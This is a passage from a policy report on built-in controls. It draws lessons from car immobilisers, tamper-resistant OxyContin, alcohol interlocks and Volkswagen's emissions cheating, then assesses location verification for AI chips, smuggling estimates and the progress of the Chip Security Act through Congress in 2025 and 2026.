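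Immobilisers were still good value. A car had a 0.5% risk of theft each year and lasted about 14.5 years, so 100 cars would suffer about seven thefts over their lifetimes. Immobilisers prevented 40% of these, so fitting them to about 34 cars prevented one theft, at a cost of €1,700 (€50 per car). The 2013 paper cites estimates that a vehicle theft costs society between €5,000 and €12,000.

Immobilisers worked best against the least determined thieves. They roughly halved thefts in the two cheapest classes of car. In the most expensive class, which thieves had stolen about four times as often as the cheapest, the estimated fall was about 15% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Police investigators gave the researchers a plausible explanation: an immobiliser stops someone who wants a ride home after a night out, but a professional who plans to sell the car will steal the key or take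 the car away on a lorry.

About ten years after the mandate, professional thieves also learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Ten years of protection is still a good result for a €50 part, and the researchers had worried that thieves might defeat it sooner because they would all be working on the same device.

Two related studies suggest that the Dutch result was not a fluke. In *The great American car crime decline*, Farrell (2025) found that thefts of American vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched control group. This effect is larger than the Dutch one, but some of it could come from thieves choosing unprotected vehicles instead. Vollaard and van Ours also studied a change in the Dutch building code that required better built-in security in new homes. The risk of burglary in those homes fell by 26%, and they found no evidence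 that burglars moved to older homes. Displacement is therefore common enough to check for, but it doesn't always happen.

An immobiliser fits well with Sarewitz and Nelson's rule that a device should itself contain most of the cause and effect linking the problem to its solution, at least for thieves who need to start the engine. It also avoided the ELD's main difficulty, because preventing theft was the real goal and researchers could count thefts directly.

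### OxyContin and the shift to heroin

Displacement can do more damage than the original problem. OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller designed to release its dose slowly, but people who misused it often crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. No law required the change, but Purdue stopped supplying the old version, so users could not choose it.

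Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, used another form of difference-in-differences, comparing states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. If the new pills affected drug deaths, the effect should be greatest in the states where misuse of the old ones had been most common. Heroin deaths rose much more in those states, starting immediately after the new pills appeared. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the increase in heroin deaths since 2010 to the new pills. They found less evidence that total opioid deaths fell in those states relative to others.

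The timing makes this persuasive, though the states may have differed in other ways. States with high OxyContin misuse may also have had high misuse of similar painkillers, such as Opana ER. Fentanyl, a much more powerful opioid, later spread unevenly through the illegal market, which makes the new pills' effects in later years harder to separate from fentanyl's. The new pills may also have stopped some people from starting to misuse opioids, a benefit that would take longer to appear.

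Purdue's device made the pills harder to abuse, but it did nothing about addiction, and existing users could easily get a more dangerous substitute. Similarly, the benefit of an AI model refusing a dangerous request depends on whether the user gives up or finds another model that will answer.

### Alcohol interlocks while fitted and after removal

An alcohol interlock prevents a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol. Courts and licensing agencies usually require it only for people with a record of drink-driving. Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in 2011 and found that drivers with interlocks typically had about two-thirds fewer new arrests for drink-driving than comparable drivers with suspended licences. After the interlocks were removed, the difference largely disappeared.

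Some of the studies could have been misleading, because drivers who agree to an interlock may be more careful than those who avoid one. In a Maryland trial reported in 1999, Beck and colleagues dealt with this problem by randomly assigning 1,387 repeat offenders to either an interlock programme or the usual treatment. The programme reduced the risk of another alcohol-related traffic offence by about 65% in the first year. In a later Maryland trial, offenders in a two-year programme continued to do somewhat better for two years after it ended. So the effect may sometimes last after the device is removed, but it seems to be much stronger while the device is in the car.

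One would expect this from a device that changes the car more than the driver. Weinberg thought that was an advantage, since a government could make the roads safer without first curing anyone's drinking. But the government has to get the device into the car and keep it there, and many offenders avoid installation by waiting out a suspension or driving someone else's car.

Interlocks therefore work best with some institutional help. A court has to order installation, a technician has to check for tampering, and somebody has to act when a driver repeatedly fails the breath test.

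### Volkswagen's emissions software

In all these cases, people subject to the control, or affected by it, tried to evade it. Volkswagen built the control itself and used it to deceive the regulator. American law limited how much nitrogen oxide a diesel car could emit, and officials checked compliance largely through laboratory tests. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where emissions reached up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

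People outside the official testing system exposed the deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed within the limit in most conditions. The engineers published their results in 2014.

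California's air regulator then began its own investigation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but new tests still showed excess emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models for sale.

This case shows that a test can fail completely if the company knows exactly what the test looks like. The road tests worked because they measured the pollution itself, in conditions the software did not recognise as a test. A single case can't show how often manufacturers cheat, and this one is famous because investigators caught it.

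Attestation on AI chips has a related limit, because a customer can use approved software for a forbidden purpose. To detect this, an inspector would need evidence from outside the chip, such as the customer's records.

### What changes when the opponent is a state

Car thieves, truck drivers and drink-drivers mostly have little money and limited technical skill. A government that wants advanced AI chips can buy samples, hire specialists to take them apart and spend years looking for a weakness. It can then share the method with all its smugglers. Professional car thieves took about ten years to defeat the immobiliser's electronics, and a well-funded state would probably need less time to defeat a similarly difficult device.

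The result for expensive cars is more relevant to AI chips than the average for all cars, because an advanced chip is valuable and easy to resell, and a state-backed buyer is more like a professional thief than a joyrider. A fall of 15%, with a real chance of no effect, is a more sensible starting estimate than 40%. Even 15% may be optimistic against a state, although chip designers could spend far more than €50 on protection.

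States also have substitutes that individuals lack, such as the domestic chips that Vipra expects them to develop in response to on-chip controls. The comparison with OxyContin is inexact because heroin was more dangerous than the pills it replaced, while a buyer who switches to weaker domestic chips loses computing power. That loss could count as a success for an export control for a time, though the success would be smaller if the extra demand helped the domestic industry catch up.

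AI controls have some advantages over car immobilisers. Replacing nearly all the cars on the road takes about 25 years, according to Van Ours and Vollaard, but data centres replace their chips much sooner. A mandate could therefore cover most of the computing power in use within a few years, and judging by the immobiliser estimates, high coverage matters a great deal. Large data centres are also easier to find than private cars, and there are far fewer to inspect.

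Measuring the result is the harder problem. Police record thousands of car thefts, so even a modest change shows up in the data. Estimates of chip smuggling are far too rough to show such a change. The most serious AI accidents may never have happened before, so researchers could not estimate a device's effect on them by comparing one year with the next.

Governments could make some of this easier by introducing controls in stages. If they required a location check on some chip models or export destinations first and on the rest a year later, researchers could compare the two groups in the meantime, much as they did with Dutch cars. Investigators would need to search both groups equally hard, or they might find more smuggling among the chips with the check just because they looked harder there. They would also have to monitor the chips without the check, since a fall in smuggling among the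 chips with it could just mean that smugglers had switched to the others.

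## Engineering assessments of controls on chips

Companies could introduce location verification fairly soon, unlike most other controls proposed for AI chips. The physics is simple. Most of the difficulty lies in proving which chip answered a signal and deciding what to do when none does.

### How a ping limits where a chip can be

A location check measures how long a chip takes to send a signed reply to a "landmark server" at a known place. Each time, the server sends a new random number for the chip to sign, so a smuggler can't record one reply and reuse it.

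If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from a server to a chip and back, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light in a vacuum. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which would put the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. The smaller radius is more useful but less certain, because a smuggler could in principle use a radio link, which carries signals at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. A regulator who needs evidence for a court should use the larger radius, but could use the smaller one to decide where to send an inspector.

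*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a study of location checks on rented GPUs, points out that a slow reply to a server near a forbidden region does not show that the chip is outside that region, because a smuggler can add delay. Only a fast reply proves anything, namely that the chip is near the server. Location checks are therefore better at letting honest owners show where their chips are than at finding smuggled ones, since a smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen would probably disconnect it.

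Chips with honest owners will also fail to reply sometimes, because of repairs, power cuts and network faults. If a system covered a million chips and 0.1% failed a check on a given day for innocent reasons, the operator would get 1,000 false alerts. Waiting a week before acting would remove most of these alerts, but it would give a smuggler a week's head start.

Precision depends on how close the nearest landmark server is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports a limit of 79 kilometres for a recent NVIDIA GPU in an area with many servers, and 298 kilometres for an older one that was further from its nearest reliable server. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a limit of 298 kilometres could not show that a chip there was outside China. Several servers in different directions can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within the distance limit for each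 of them.

### Proving which chip answered

A signed reply identifies a chip only if nobody else has its key. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that NVIDIA's security features were not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Researchers have repeatedly defeated secure hardware in laboratories. A smuggler who copied a chip's key could install it in a decoy, leave the decoy in the approved data centre and take the real chip elsewhere.

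Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of by a key. Their test makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from one GPU to the next. Before a chip went on sale, someone would record its results for many starting numbers. Later, a landmark server would send it one of those numbers and compare the chip's answer with the record. In a trial with 24 of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs, a single test identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two tests raised this to 100%.

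This result is promising but a long way from a working system. Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling millions apart, and the researchers have not shown that the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or heats up. Timing is another difficulty, because each test takes about 2.9 seconds. If that varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the uncertainty in the chip's distance would grow by about 4,350 kilometres. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an attacker could use this variation to hide that a chip had been moved, or find a way to run the test faster.

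### CSET's preferred system

In September 2026, CSET compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which can use satellites, the layout of the network or pings. The criteria were verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only pings and physical inspections met all four, as Feldgoise explained to Tavenner. All the others fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from IAPS, the institute behind Avellar's guide, also favored pings over GPS, which is more precise but easier to fake.

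Avellar rates the "random return request" as highly effective, although it resembles a method CSET rejected. Under such a request, a customer has to send a selected chip back at short notice. The assessments probably differ because Avellar considers a method useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if someone can evade it, while CSET wants any method that companies use to meet all four criteria.

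CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This strongly supports pings, although the scenarios could all share a mistaken assumption, for example about how often smugglers copy keys. The comparison measures only detection, so it does not weaken CSET's case for using inspections to follow up leads.

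Pings and inspections are also vulnerable to different tricks, so there is good reason to use both. Avellar describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme in which real servers went to China and non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, were left for inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The replicas could not have answered a signed ping. A working decoy with a copied key might have, but an inspector who opened it would have had a good chance of noticing that the expensive chip was missing.

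CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for tracking where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers. NVIDIA, for instance, would have a commercial reason not to look hard for evidence against its own customers. BIS does not yet accredit outside auditors for export controls, according to Avellar, so it would probably have to set up this certification from scratch. CSET would let companies try different methods at first, and BIS could later require whichever worked best.

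CSET supports the idea only with reservations, and warns that its "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, draws on the study to argue against the idea. The paper notes that some export-controlled chips lack the secure area that would sign the replies, and that chips can lose their connection.

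R Street's main objection is that a location check would give the secure area a new route to the network, which attackers could exploit. The secure area exists to protect a customer's data even from the cloud company that owns the machine, and R Street argues that the new route would defeat this purpose. Attackers could also flood the landmark servers with traffic or tamper with the delays. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, argues that the software could confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not let anyone see its models or data.

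These arguments partly address different questions, since the CAIS Action Fund describes what the software is meant to do and R Street worries about what an attacker could make it do. R Street is right that extra code in a sensitive place adds risk. But it goes too far in suggesting that a location check would make the secure area pointless, because NVIDIA's chips already send signed statements over the network for ordinary attestation.

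### What a ping system would cost

CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The two may have had systems of different sizes in mind. IAPS assumed several dozen landmark servers, according to Ansari, while R Street reports that CSET's range is 39 to 500.

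Spread over 40 servers and four years, $1 million comes to $6,250 per server per year. With 500 servers, it comes to $500. The larger amount could pay to rent a server, but neither leaves much to pay people to maintain the list of chips, handle complaints and follow up on alerts. By comparison, the Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to cost BIS $12 million, mainly for staff. The IAPS figure therefore seems plausible for the technical network but too low for a system that would catch smugglers.

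Even a much higher cost would be small next to the value of the chips. The Super Micro case involved about 80,000 chips in servers worth $2.5 billion, by Epoch AI's count, or about $31,000 per chip. A system that cost 100 times the IAPS estimate and covered a million chips would add $100 to the cost of each. Money is probably not the main obstacle, although it matters who pays.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

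Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The 90% range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide because Epoch AI had to estimate undetected smuggling.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first began with indictments and news investigations, which together alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to sell, adjusted for sales that bypassed them, and gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is somewhat reassuring,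 but both methods rely on journalists' investigations, and the same chips may appear in both.

The detection rate makes the biggest difference to the total. Epoch AI considered rates from 10% to 80%. If all the alleged chips had reached China, a rate of 10% would imply a total of 3 million chips, and a rate of 80% would imply 375,000.

Trade records provide a rough check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' records of their trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as how they record goods that pass through a third country, but a $3.2 billion gap in server trade on this route is hard to dismiss.

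A location system could reduce the uncertainty even if it deterred no smugglers. If the system confirmed that 97% of its chips were in approved places, smugglers could have taken at most 3%, apart from any they had replaced with decoys. Officials currently have no such upper limit. But pings would not show whether Chinese customers were renting chips in other countries. Such rentals are generally legal, and Epoch AI's estimate excludes them.

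### Twenty mechanisms at different stages

Location verification is one of the more mature ideas in Ansari's survey of 20 hardware-level mechanisms. Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale based on published research, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table gives examples from each level.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
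| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software-based location checks, customer identity checks, a chip registry |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, off switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

None of the mechanisms in the first row needs a new chip, and inspections and export controls are institutional rules. Much of the "hardware-level governance" that is ready to use consists of people checking hardware or companies using records they already keep.

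Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least ready. A government can demand records from its own companies and prosecute them for lying. It can't do this to a rival state, so a treaty needs evidence that the rival can't easily fake and that doesn't reveal the rival's secrets. On-chip metering and proof of training are meant to provide that evidence, but both still need research.

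Proof of training is a way for an inspector to check a developer's record of how a model was trained. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records the data used. The inspector picks a few stretches at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that this produces the next saved copy. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, but a few stretches might be enough to expose a false record. The inspector needs a computer that the developer also trusts, and researchers have yet to develop a version of the method that is both efficient and provably secure.

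Chips have enough room for metering hardware. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks, each using fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design, FlexHEG, does the metering in a single guarded processor, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest option is to reuse the chip's existing counters, but Ansari thinks this would be the weakest against a determined opponent, because the chip's own control software can access those counters.

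In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, assessed two ways of restricting chips. Ansari's account shows that both still need a lot of development. The first, offline licensing, would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its licence ran out. RAND noted that Intel already sold processors with features that customers could pay to unlock, so the basic idea was commercially viable. The second would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed group of approved chips, to prevent anyone from assembling enough of them for a very large training run.

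In April 2026, Ansari still rated off switches as needing research and built-in networking limits as speculative. Networking limits may also be losing their value, because startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small by current standards, but the technique is improving quickly.

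Results from cooperative users can also be misleading. In one test that Ansari cites, software identified AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer who disguises the training.

Ansari therefore suggests aiming for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. International nuclear inspectors use seals in a similar way, since a state can break a seal but the inspectors will see that it did. This aim seems more realistic against a state with a good laboratory, but it requires someone to visit and check the seal.

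### How quickly a control could cover most chips

A control built only into new chips does not affect the chips already in use. But AI chip sales are growing so fast that new chips soon outnumber old ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024.

If that growth is steady, the total computing power ever sold also doubles every nine months. Call the total 1 on the day the control first appears. After *t* months the total is 2^(*t*/9), of which 1 is still the old, uncontrolled stock. The controlled share is therefore

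1 − 2^(−*t*/9)

This gives 50% after 9 months, 75% after 18 and about 94% after 36.

The formula assumes that every new chip has the control and that no old chip wears out. Its result is also sensitive to the growth rate. If sales doubled only every 18 months, the share after 18 months would be 50% instead of 75%.

Even when most chips have location checks, many can remain without them. Smugglers are thought to have moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. If that was 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million. If every new chip after that included a location check, the uncontrolled share would fall to 6% within three years, but up to 22 million H100-equivalents would still lack one. Smugglers would need only some of them, although older chips will become less attractive as newer ones improve.

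Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. At current growth, the stock of chips without controls would quadruple in the first 18 months. If development took four years and growth somehow kept up, the stock would increase about 40-fold. This is a reason to start with something simpler rather than wait for a perfect chip.

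A firmware update is the obvious way to add a control to chips already in use. Firmware is the basic software that controls a device, and the manufacturer can change it after the sale. If 80% of the computing power in use could run a location update, and owners installed it on 90% of that, the control would cover 72% of computing power as soon as they finished. A control built only into new chips would take about 17 months to reach the same share, not counting design time.

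NVIDIA also chose to work with existing chips. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had built a location feature as an optional software update, using security functions its GPUs already had. Smugglers will not install an optional update, so the missing 28% in the example would include most of the chips that officials want to find. A control in new chips reaches all buyers, including dishonest ones.

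*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that engineers could develop an add-on device, made up of a secure processor and an enclosure that fits around an existing chip, in one to two years, with another year to manufacture and install it. The device could extend controls to older chips without relying only on software, but technicians would need access to the servers, and the owners of smuggled chips would not grant it.

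### The cost of repairing a flaw

Any control may turn out to have a flaw, and the most secure options can be the hardest to repair. CSET compared three places to put the function that signs a chip's replies, and R Street summarises the trade-off. The last column of this table adds what a repair would involve.

| Where the chip signs its replies | Security | Chips already sold | Repairing a flaw |
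|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Lowest | Covered | Ordinary software update |
| Firmware | Medium | Covered if they support the update | Signed update from the manufacturer |
| Hardware | Highest | Not covered | Often a new chip |

CSET recommends firmware controls. R Street calls them merely the "least bad" choice, which is true but a weak criticism. Regulators may need a control that is weaker than hardware but stronger than software while they learn how smugglers respond.

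Fixing a flaw with a firmware update could cost far less than replacing the chips. The manufacturer can send an update to a million connected chips for little more than the cost of writing and testing it. Replacing a million chips at the $31,000 each implied by the Super Micro case would cost $31 billion, so a government would be more likely to accept the flaw.

In the design with 10,000 security blocks, each block checks a licence against a public key built into the circuit. Anyone who stole the matching secret key from the licensing agency could license any of these chips, and no update could make the chips reject licences signed with it. Having 10,000 blocks would not help, because they would all accept the same forged licence. A key that updates can replace avoids this problem but gives an attacker another part of the system to attack.

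By contrast, stealing a single chip's own signing key does limited damage. If the operator finds out, it can stop accepting that key and ask the owner to account for that chip. A method of copying keys that works on every chip of the same model is more dangerous. Once smugglers had such a method, a valid signature from any of those chips would prove much less, and the operator might not find out for months.

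Human inspectors usually fail more independently than chips do. Suppose each of 100 inspectors has a 1% chance of taking bribes, independently of the others, and a chip design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. On average, both systems lose 1% of their checks. But the chance that 10 or more inspectors are corrupt is less than one in a million, while the chance that every chip check fails together is one in 100. Inspectors can share weaknesses too. The replica servers in the Super Micro case might have fooled anyone who checked only the serial numbers, but an agency can correct that by the next morning with a new instruction.

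Offline sites complicate both detection and repair. Some owners keep their most sensitive computers off the internet, so the chips can't answer outside pings or receive remote updates. A regulator could exempt these sites, but smugglers would then have a reason to claim the exemption. The regulator could instead send inspectors, who could also install updates from a disk. This would be manageable for a few military or government data centres, but much less so if thousands of private companies asked for the same treatment.

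A shared flaw can also come from the mathematics. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithm, so the effect on chip attestation, if any, is unknown.

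If the weaknesses ever let someone forge the signatures that AI chips use, a smuggler could fake a chip's replies without opening the chip. Ansari notes that when a security method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the hardware has to be replaced. Designers could reduce this risk by letting an update change the signature algorithm, as long as the update has a signature nobody can forge.

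## What happened when chip tracking was proposed and deployed, 2025 to 2026

As of December 5, 2026, a bill to require chip tracking had not become law, almost 19 months after lawmakers introduced it. NVIDIA had made its own tracking tool compulsory for one group of customers, but it announced this only the day before Congress questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Chip tracking should have been an easy case for the idea that built-in controls spread readily, because the basic technique is simple, one company designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and both parties in Congress want to stop smuggling.

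### How the bill changed

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, originally planned to have regulators write rules both for tracking exported chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* in May 2025. Foster, a former physicist who has designed computer chips, said that much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts agreed.

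Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Republican, was the lead sponsor, and Foster was the co-lead. As introduced, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) left out the start-up lock but gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips sold abroad. It also told Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and to require any additional mechanism it judged appropriate, so a switch that disabled smuggled chips was still possible.

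The sponsors also said tracking could benefit the industry, because if it made smuggling easier to detect, the United States could relax some export controls and allow larger shipments to friendly countries.

Later versions gave Commerce more time and more choice. A July 2025 draft filed with the House Rules Committee already counted on-site audits and company certifications as security mechanisms. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a draft from late August, kept those options and doubled the deadline. It still contained a drafter's bracketed question about what record Commerce should keep. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The most detailed version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June for the annual defence bill.

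| Version | Deadline | What Commerce must require | Methods that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | Location verification | None listed |
| August 2025 draft | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification | Audits, certifications, pings or others |
| March 2026 committee text | One year | A way to verify whether chips have gone to "destinations of concern", as far as practicable | About four options, including audits and pings |
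| June 2026 amendment | One year, with a report after 210 days and a draft rule after 270 | The same, as far as Commerce's own report recommends | Audits, attestations, pings or others |

The change from "location verification" to detecting diversion could allow chip tracking to reveal less about honest customers. A mechanism could meet the new standard by showing that a chip is not in a "destination of concern", such as China, without showing where it is. These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds. However, the June amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would undo much of the privacy gain.

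Under the terms in the last row, Commerce would also have a good deal of control over its own obligations. It would recommend a set of mechanisms in its report to Congress, and the final rule would not have to go beyond those recommendations. If the department disliked tracking, it could limit what the rule had to require by recommending little.

If the president signed the June wording on December 20, 2026, the report would be due by July 18, 2027, the draft rule by September 16 and the final rule by December 20. Commerce would then have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to require them. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated, the total computing power of all AI chips ever sold would increase about 2.5-fold in the first year. The rule would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would probably miss many of the chips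 already in foreign data centres.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks these timeframes are far too long and assumes that industry pressure extended them. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. This objection seems right, because a smuggler who knows when the inspector is coming has time to prepare, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case show. Commerce could fix this by requiring short-notice visits in its regulations.

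### What the bill would and would not require

The June amendment lists three methods and allows others. Auditors could visit the approved site and count the chips. A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable could attest that it can account for all of them, if it securely controls their operation, repair and disposal. Or a landmark server could ping the chips using secure software or firmware. Commerce could vary the method by region and by company. For example, it might accept a written attestation from a large American cloud company but require pings from a new reseller in Malaysia.

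The bill is hard to count as a victory for embedded mechanisms, because Commerce could carry it out entirely with auditors and paperwork. But limited staff would push Commerce towards embedded mechanisms. The 10 extra staff in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate could not visit many data centres on top of their other work, so Commerce would probably have to rely on pings, private auditors or companies' own attestations.

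The August 2025 and June 2026 versions of the bill would neither require Commerce to mandate kill switches nor forbid them, though supporters and opponents often describe the bill as excluding them. Under the June text, nothing in the bill "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a lock that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). A similar clause covers tracking that needs physical changes to the hardware. The bill also expressly preserves the department's other export-control powers.

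Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

The Budget Office expects very few additional people and companies to face penalties because of the bill. It made that forecast to estimate government revenue, not how much smuggling would stop, and a successful deterrent might also produce few penalties. Still, nobody in the government seems to have predicted a large rise in prosecutions.

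The bill became less technical as it advanced. Foster's start-up lock became a study of ways to disable smuggled chips, and by August 2025 the bill no longer included the study. This fits the prediction that controls that report information meet less resistance than those that can switch a chip off, but politics may not explain all of the change. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, points out that on-site audits protect owners who keep their chips offline and so can't answer pings.

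### From the committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors announced charges against a co-founder of Super Micro. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the bill new urgency.

Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote, in which members call out their votes and nobody counts them. Congress Docket lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0, and Bill Huizenga's office gave the same figure in *UNANIMOUS*. Both accounts are probably accurate. Govly's *Markup on Various Measures* (2026), a summary of the meeting, notes that the committee postponed its recorded votes, so members seem to have approved the bill by voice first and then by name, and the 42–0 count stands as the result.

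In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast said that if the United States was going to export advanced chips, it needed confidence that the Chinese military would not get them. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the Trump administration's technical help and from industry feedback. That feedback may explain some of the extra flexibility.

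Few bills become law on their own, so the sponsors tried to attach theirs to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July, a package of changes to the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two other bills, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on the website of Jim Banks's Senate office. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and others of that class to China for 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

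Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last senior lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He backed the three bills on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but had not released the final text by December 4. The tracking bill will probably become law, though its wording could still change.

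The two companion bills offer a rough comparison for the adoption claim, since neither puts anything into a chip. One bans sales and the other relies on diplomacy. The House committee advanced both along with the tracking bill, the Senate package included all three, and the leaders agreed to all three together. The tracking bill progressed exactly as far as the other two, but combining them in the defence bill would hide any modest difference in how popular they were.

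### Whether tracking was feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that NVIDIA's own representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

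Foster sponsors the bill, so his recollection of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. But NVIDIA had released a tool that estimates chips' locations months before he gave the interview, which supports his account. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The Fund argues that the trade associations set an impossible condition by asking for proof at global scale before any mandate while opposing the deployment that could supply it.

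A tool that works for willing customers may still fail against smugglers, so the industry had a better argument than "infeasible" suggests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that adversaries could deceive location checks and that the checks are untested at scale. It also compares the bill to the Clipper chip, but the comparison fits the trust problem better than the technical one, since a ping reveals only a chip's approximate location.

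### The dispute over back doors

Chip tracking drew foreign distrust before any was deployed. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no evidence of a back door.

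NVIDIA denied the allegation. In a post on its blog the following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and should never have them. Like the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, he cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

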